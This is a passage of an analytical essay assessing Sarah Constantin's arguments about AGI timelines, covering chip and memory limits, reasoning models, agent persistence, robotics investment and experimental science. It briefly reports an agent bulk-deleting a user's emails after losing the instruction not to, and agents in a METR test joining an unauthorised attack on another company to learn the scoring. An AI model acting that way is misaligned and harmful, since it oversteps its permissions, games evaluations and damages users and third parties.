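None of this shows that agency is impossible, and Constantin did not say it was. She argued that it would not come soon because nobody knew how to build it and researchers had little professional incentive to try. Most machine-learning researchers, she argued, make rapid incremental progress on neural networks because it brings them immediate professional success, which attempting something fundamentally different does not. The dangerous advance would therefore have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years without recognition. There are few of them and they tend to publish their ideas, so someone could find them and talk to them individually. Constantin thought it might be "remarkably tractable" to persuade them not to work too hard at getting their theories noticed, provided that the two sides of the AI debate stayed on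 speaking terms.

Constantin assumed that researchers who left the prevailing approach would ruin their careers and find no funding. She also assumed that anyone insightful enough to see what scaling lacked would be sensible enough to see that superintelligence was a bad idea. She gave up both assumptions the following year.

Even with them, persuasion is a fragile safeguard, because it has to work on nearly everyone. If twenty people could each make the advance alone, and each independently had a 90% chance of being talked out of it, the chance that all twenty would hold back is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. One reader objected that even if machine learning never produced the missing insight by itself, its success would draw in money and talent, and fifteen years later the smartest people in the world would be excited about AGI and working on related questions. On that view, the incentives that kept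 researchers on incremental work in 2023 were temporary. This was the stronger objection, since Constantin had described how a profession behaved at one moment and had given no reason to expect the same behavior as the rewards grew.

Another reader was saddened by the essay because it disputed the wrong half of the doomers' case. Constantin had denied that AGI was near and conceded that alignment was hard, and the reader would have done the reverse. Someone who thought alignment was very hard would still have good reason to worry, even if they thought AGI was far off. Delay helps if people use it to solve the problem. But because Constantin concedes that alignment is hard, the essay's reassurance depends entirely on its view of timing and on the hope of persuading the dreamers.

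The essay is often summarised with a timeline of more than ten years, but that figure is an interpretation by the person who shared it on LessWrong. *[Link] Sarah Constantin* described the essay as explaining why her expected timeline to agentic AGI was long, and added "> 10 years" in brackets. Constantin's own later summary gives no number of years, and the passages that readers quoted and argued over are about what was missing and who might supply it. Ten years is a fair guess at what "not soon" meant, but it can't be credited to her as a forecast.

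### The limits of chips

Constantin had argued in 2017 that deep learning's gains follow computing power, so it mattered to her how long computing power would go on growing. She took this up in *The Transistor Cliff*, an article in Asterisk's *03* (2023), the magazine's issue on AI. It starts from a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, in which ten times the computing power cuts a language model's prediction error, or loss, by about 11%. A thousandfold increase would therefore cut it by about 29%, since 0.89³ is roughly 0.71. The computing power that goes into a model is a product:

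C = training time × number of cores × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of time that chips spend calculating, rarely exceeds 75% because chips also have to fetch data and communicate. Training already took months, and companies were unlikely to spend years on one model. Growth would have to come mainly from faster chips or more of them.

Chips had become faster largely because transistors shrank, and Constantin gave two physical reasons why the shrinking would stop within a decade. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and below a certain size, random heat motion is enough to flip them by accident. One estimate put that limit for silicon at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, compared with 16 to 18 in the newest chips. Manufacturers also use light to print circuits, but light cannot produce features much smaller than half its wavelength, and the head of the industry's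 forecasting body expected the method to reach its limit around 2029. There were ways around both limits. Stacking transistors in layers might give ten times the density by 2030, and chips designed only for AI might be up to ten times faster. Optical switches and other replacements for the transistor might bring much larger gains, but they might also never work.

Memory looked worse, because over twenty years peak chip speed had risen 90,000-fold while the rate at which ordinary memory could deliver data had risen only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if this continued, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 before the chips spent too long waiting for data. The recent trend in AI, by her comparison, would give 631-fold growth by 2030. She said the memory-limited world would get "GPT-5 in 2040", but this was one of several scenarios. If better algorithms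 eased the memory problem by a factor of ten, she expected growth of two or three orders of magnitude by 2030.

Some of the arithmetic in Constantin's article is unreliable. She writes that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, implies 128 times the speed by 2030, which is seven doublings in seven years. Elsewhere she writes that speed doubles about every two years, which would give only about 11 times. She also puts GPT-2's training data at 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. OpenAI's 40 gigabytes of text come to something like ten billion, so compute grew a few thousandfold at most from GPT-2 to GPT-3, not the 200,000-fold she gave. With the smaller figure, growth between generations of models had slowed much less than she thought.

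The memory scenario failed quickly. It allowed a threefold rise in training computation over seven years, but outside estimates suggest a 15-fold rise in two, from about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 to about 3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The calculation had assumed that the number of examples a model processes between updates stays the same as the model grows. Developers can raise that number, which allows more arithmetic per memory access, and each processor they add brings its own memory. The largest training systems of 2024 had around 100,000 processors and cost four or five billion dollars.

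Her account of the hardware has held up better. Slides from a 2026 Stanford workshop describe a slowdown in Moore's law that is likely to get worse, particularly for memory. Stacked memory delivers more data at a time but doesn't shorten the wait for it. Companies compensated by using more chips, electricity and money, which also have limits. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build a computing cluster. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035, though labs may still be able to increase the compute in a single training run fivefold a year.

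Constantin thought AI might still advance after scaling stalled. She called scaling the "most naive, straightforward way" to improve a model. Without it, progress would depend on new algorithms, new designs and small models tuned for particular jobs. She already saw the beginnings of this in Alpaca, an open model that roughly matched GPT-3 on some tasks with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The result might be another AI winter (a long slump in funding and interest) or faster progress that was harder to predict.

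## What Constantin withdrew in 2024, and how the disputed points stand now

Constantin published *Rethinking AI* on 24 May 2024, thirteen months after her essay on why she was not a doomer, and wrote that she no longer stood by the earlier essay as written. She now thought "the way to bet" was that the industry would "sooner-or-later" build minds as fully intelligent as human ones, but she gave no date. She still wasn't worried, and she still mostly sympathised with AI developers over activists who wanted regulation. She did not know what to expect once AGI existed, and until recently she had leaned towards thinking it futile to speculate about that.

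Most of Constantin's reasons were about companies and researchers. She cited no new experiment on language models, and she still called it an oversimplification to say that "humans are basically big LLMs". The post is therefore better evidence that she expected someone to find the missing parts of intelligence than that she thought scaling had already produced them.

Her later essays are mostly about how people will use AI. In *The Great Data Integration Schlep*, Constantin (2024) argued that AI's economic effects depend on slow work inside companies. In *Tech for Thinking*, Constantin (2025) suggested that language models might be starting a new era of information, as broadcasting and social media had before them, and asked how to make it a good one. Neither essay gives a timeline for AGI.

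### Reasoning and concepts

One reader responded to *Rethinking AI* by comparing language models to the part of the mind that talks when a person is half asleep. In that state, the reader could answer a partner's simple questions but could not do mathematics, and remembered nothing afterwards. This is close to Constantin's 2019 view that GPT-2 wrote like a person who was not concentrating. The comparison soon stopped being accurate, most clearly in mathematics.

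By 2022, according to The Roots of Progress, people could dramatically improve GPT-3's mathematical reasoning by ending the prompt with "Let's think step-by-step", which led the model to work through the problem in writing before it answered. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the written steps act as a working memory. OpenAI built this step-by-step reasoning into o1, which it released four months after *Rethinking AI*. Developers train such models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the attempts that end correctly. The resulting models can do much of what Constantin had attributed to effortful attention. The training also comes close to the standard she set in 2017, that a machine should learn to reason without access to anyone's procedure, because it mostly leaves the model to work out its own method.

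In a lecture at Oxford, Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of Anthropic, said that AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and that it helped write new proofs in 2025. Later, thousands of AI agents working in parallel produced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Proofs are directly relevant to the argument from predicate logic. In 2017 Constantin doubted that systems that fit probabilities to data could handle "for all" in general. Olympiad problems often ask for a proof that something holds for every whole number, and nobody can check infinitely many cases one by one.

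Results in mathematics are less relevant to the pixel example, because people have already defined the objects. A model that proves a theorem about whole numbers does not have to learn the concept of a number from raw data. Research on what networks represent internally is a closer test, and its results are mixed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network had built a simple world model from text-like data, which Constantin's 2023 essay gave little reason to expect.

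In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, it should have applied the law to the new task, but the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Constantin's definition of a concept requires this kind of transfer. However, the networks in both studies were small and trained on one kind of data, so neither study settles what the largest models have learned.

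Whether all this refutes the 2017 essay depends partly on what counts as a breakthrough. The transformer would count as a minor advance on Constantin's 2017 scale, but reasoning training is harder to classify. It keeps the network's design and adds reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, which is much older. If it is also a minor advance, recent progress fits her claim that strong AI would need such advances. If it is only a gradual modification, that kind of change has achieved far more than she expected. Her argument that someone would have to understand concepts before building a network that learned them has held up worst, since nobody needed a theory of concepts to build the systems that now prove theorems.

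### Persistence

In May 2024, Constantin still thought there was "something special" about agency. Humans and other mammals clearly had it, and she did not think any current model did. She admitted she did not fully understand agency. It might include awareness of one's own existence, which she thought an AI would need before it could robustly protect itself or accumulate resources.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, reported in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after METR published the method, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The error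 has usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and is larger for recent models. Even if the latest figure were twice the true one, horizons would have tripled.

Kwa warned that a horizon is not the time for which an AI can work independently. It is the amount of human labour the AI can replace at a 50% success rate, and the AI usually works much faster. Fifty per cent is also a low standard for persistence. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. If its horizon is H hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is:

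p(t) = 2^(−t/H)

With a ten-hour horizon, the agent would complete a ten-hour task half the time and a forty-hour task only 6% of the time. It would succeed at least 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. Real mistakes are not so evenly spread, and an agent that notices its errors can recover, but the example shows why an agent with a long horizon can still fail often.

Programmers noticed the improvement in their own work. Willison (2026), a programming blogger, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy credited their quality, long-term coherence and tenacity. AutoGPT had lacked tenacity in 2023. In October Willison (2026) described a programmer who asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 whether it could reproduce the chip and memory of an old Nintendo console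 inside the weights of a language model, and then told it to go ahead. Opus apparently found and used a set of tests for the console's processor that someone had released fifteen years earlier. The games ran, but very slowly.

Rebuilding a console in such a different form is similar to carrying knowledge from one representation to another, which Constantin's chess engine could not do. The two are not quite the same, since the programmer chose both the goal and the new form. Agents can lose a goal in much more ordinary circumstances. When an agent's record of its work grows too long for the model to read, software condenses it into a summary, a step called compaction. Understanding AI's *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* describes a woman who asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. Compaction dropped the second half of the request, and the agent began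 deleting her emails in bulk. This is a small version of the ontology problem, because the agent lost its goal when the record holding it changed form. Developers have reduced the problem by letting agents keep notes and results in files on the user's computer, which compaction does not shorten.

METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an unauthorised attack on another company during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This behaviour is hard to describe without saying that the agents pursued a goal. Constantin's denial may have been right about the models of May 2024, but it does not hold for the agents of 2026, at least if agency means persisting towards a goal and choosing how to reach it. This evidence does not show whether the agents are aware of their own existence, and it is not clear that they would need such awareness to do what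 they did.

### The expensive route

Constantin reversed herself most completely on investment in robots trained with AI. In 2023 she had thought nobody would put serious resources into them, when even conventional robots were common only in car and electronics factories. She later wrote, "I feel a little silly about this". Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, had since raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Skild had reportedly raised close to $300 million for a general model to control robots, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li was starting a company to work on spatial reasoning.

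By 2024 she also thought unorthodox researchers could find funding and respect. She had once distinguished working engineers from people who dreamed about AGI, but Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had joined an AGI company. This undermined her hope of talking the few dreamers out of pursuing AGI. She had since met people who seemed to understand what scaling lacked but still wanted to build AGI.

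Her old view came from examples of stagnation. Nuclear power was not widespread, gene therapy had stalled for more than a decade, and nobody was making a serious effort at molecular nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). She concluded that valuable things often go undone because people are cliquish, narrow-minded and lazy. She now wrote that this view overlooked selection. If whichever group builds the most powerful technology stands to make a great deal of money, the typical group's faults matter much less, because the money goes to the exceptions. For example, if each of fifty teams independently has a 5% chance of trying a difficult approach, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

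This is a good argument that somebody will try, provided that the reward is large and nobody forbids it by force, a condition Constantin included. It does not show that the attempt will succeed, as her own example of Tesla illustrates. Tesla had taken the ambitious route of making cars drive with cameras alone, without laser sensors. She thought it had the most advanced autonomy on the market, though she said she no longer followed the field closely. But in 2024 Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, while Waymo was already carrying passengers in cars with laser sensors and nobody at the wheel.

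Selection also works only where investors can expect to profit. In *The Dream Machine*, a later post about her job at an organisation that advises donors, Constantin wrote that venture capitalists rarely pay someone to open a laboratory and look for a discovery. Early research in biotechnology, materials and hardware mostly happens in universities, national laboratories and large companies. AI robotics has attracted far more money than most of this research ever gets.

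Investment has continued. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion in a further round, at a valuation of $39 billion. Two months later it reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, or roughly 72 parts an hour. This was a single task, in an industry that already used more robots than almost any other. So Constantin was right to abandon her prediction that nobody would pay. But numbers like these do not resolve her older doubt about whether such robots can compete on price with conventional ones.

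### Knowledge that needs experiments

Constantin withdrew very little of what she had said about the physical world. She still held that mastering it requires interacting with it, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She thought a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She was also willing to bet that no version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, would replace in vitro experiments, which test a substance outside a living body. Under the terms she proposed, every drug entering clinical trials would still have been tested in vitro before it was tested in animals.

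She will probably win the bet, but it is a poor test of the claim. In vitro tests are cheap compared with trials on animals and people, and regulators expect some of them, such as checks for damage to DNA, so companies would keep running them even if AI's designs nearly always worked. The number of designs a laboratory has to try for each success would be a more informative measure.

AI can already produce designs that work. *Second Half of AI for Science* (amberljc, 2026) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Laboratory tests later validated them. Even a modest success rate would be valuable. If one design in ten works, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90% at 22 attempts. A laboratory would need to test only a few dozen designs, but it would still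 have to test them because it could not tell in advance which would work.

The Virtual Lab is some evidence against the strong form of Constantin's view, since its agents designed molecules that later passed laboratory tests. But researchers still needed those tests to show that the designs worked, and programs such as AlphaFold learned from decades of measurements on real proteins. Binding to a target is also an early step in developing a drug, and a nanobody that binds may still be toxic or useless as a drug. AI can make experiments more productive without making them unnecessary, which is roughly what she was betting on.

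Much of what an AI would need to know about industry is not public, either. In her essay on data integration, Constantin described factories that keep records on paper, in scanned forms or inside individual machines, and departments that refuse to share them. One company required potential suppliers to spend over $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything. Even complete data can be ambiguous. Software cannot determine from a table alone whether two identical columns are one sensor's readings copied twice or readings from two sensors that happened to agree because of a setting on the machine that day. Constantin concluded that AI could be extremely valuable to such companies but would spread "at the speed of human adaptation", as computers had.

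Several readers thought this would delay AI less than she implied. One said that large companies already understood the value of their data and that AI would itself speed up the cleaning, so the connections would take a few years at most. Another argued that a sufficiently capable AI could bypass existing companies by reading published research and running its own experiments with robots. A third thought an "AI experimenter" might be possible within a few years for biology that needs only pipetting and imaging, but probably not for the full range of bench chemistry. An AI that ran its own laboratory would meet Constantin's requirement that it learn from the physical world, but the work would no longer be limited to a human pace.

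Disagreement about that pace partly explains why forecasts still differ so much. In a debate in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the same month that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough, but lists being "unagentic" among its remaining faults. These dates are for different milestones. AI research happens largely on computers, and Alexander defines AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, whereas full automation also includes the factories and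 laboratories where Constantin expected slower progress.
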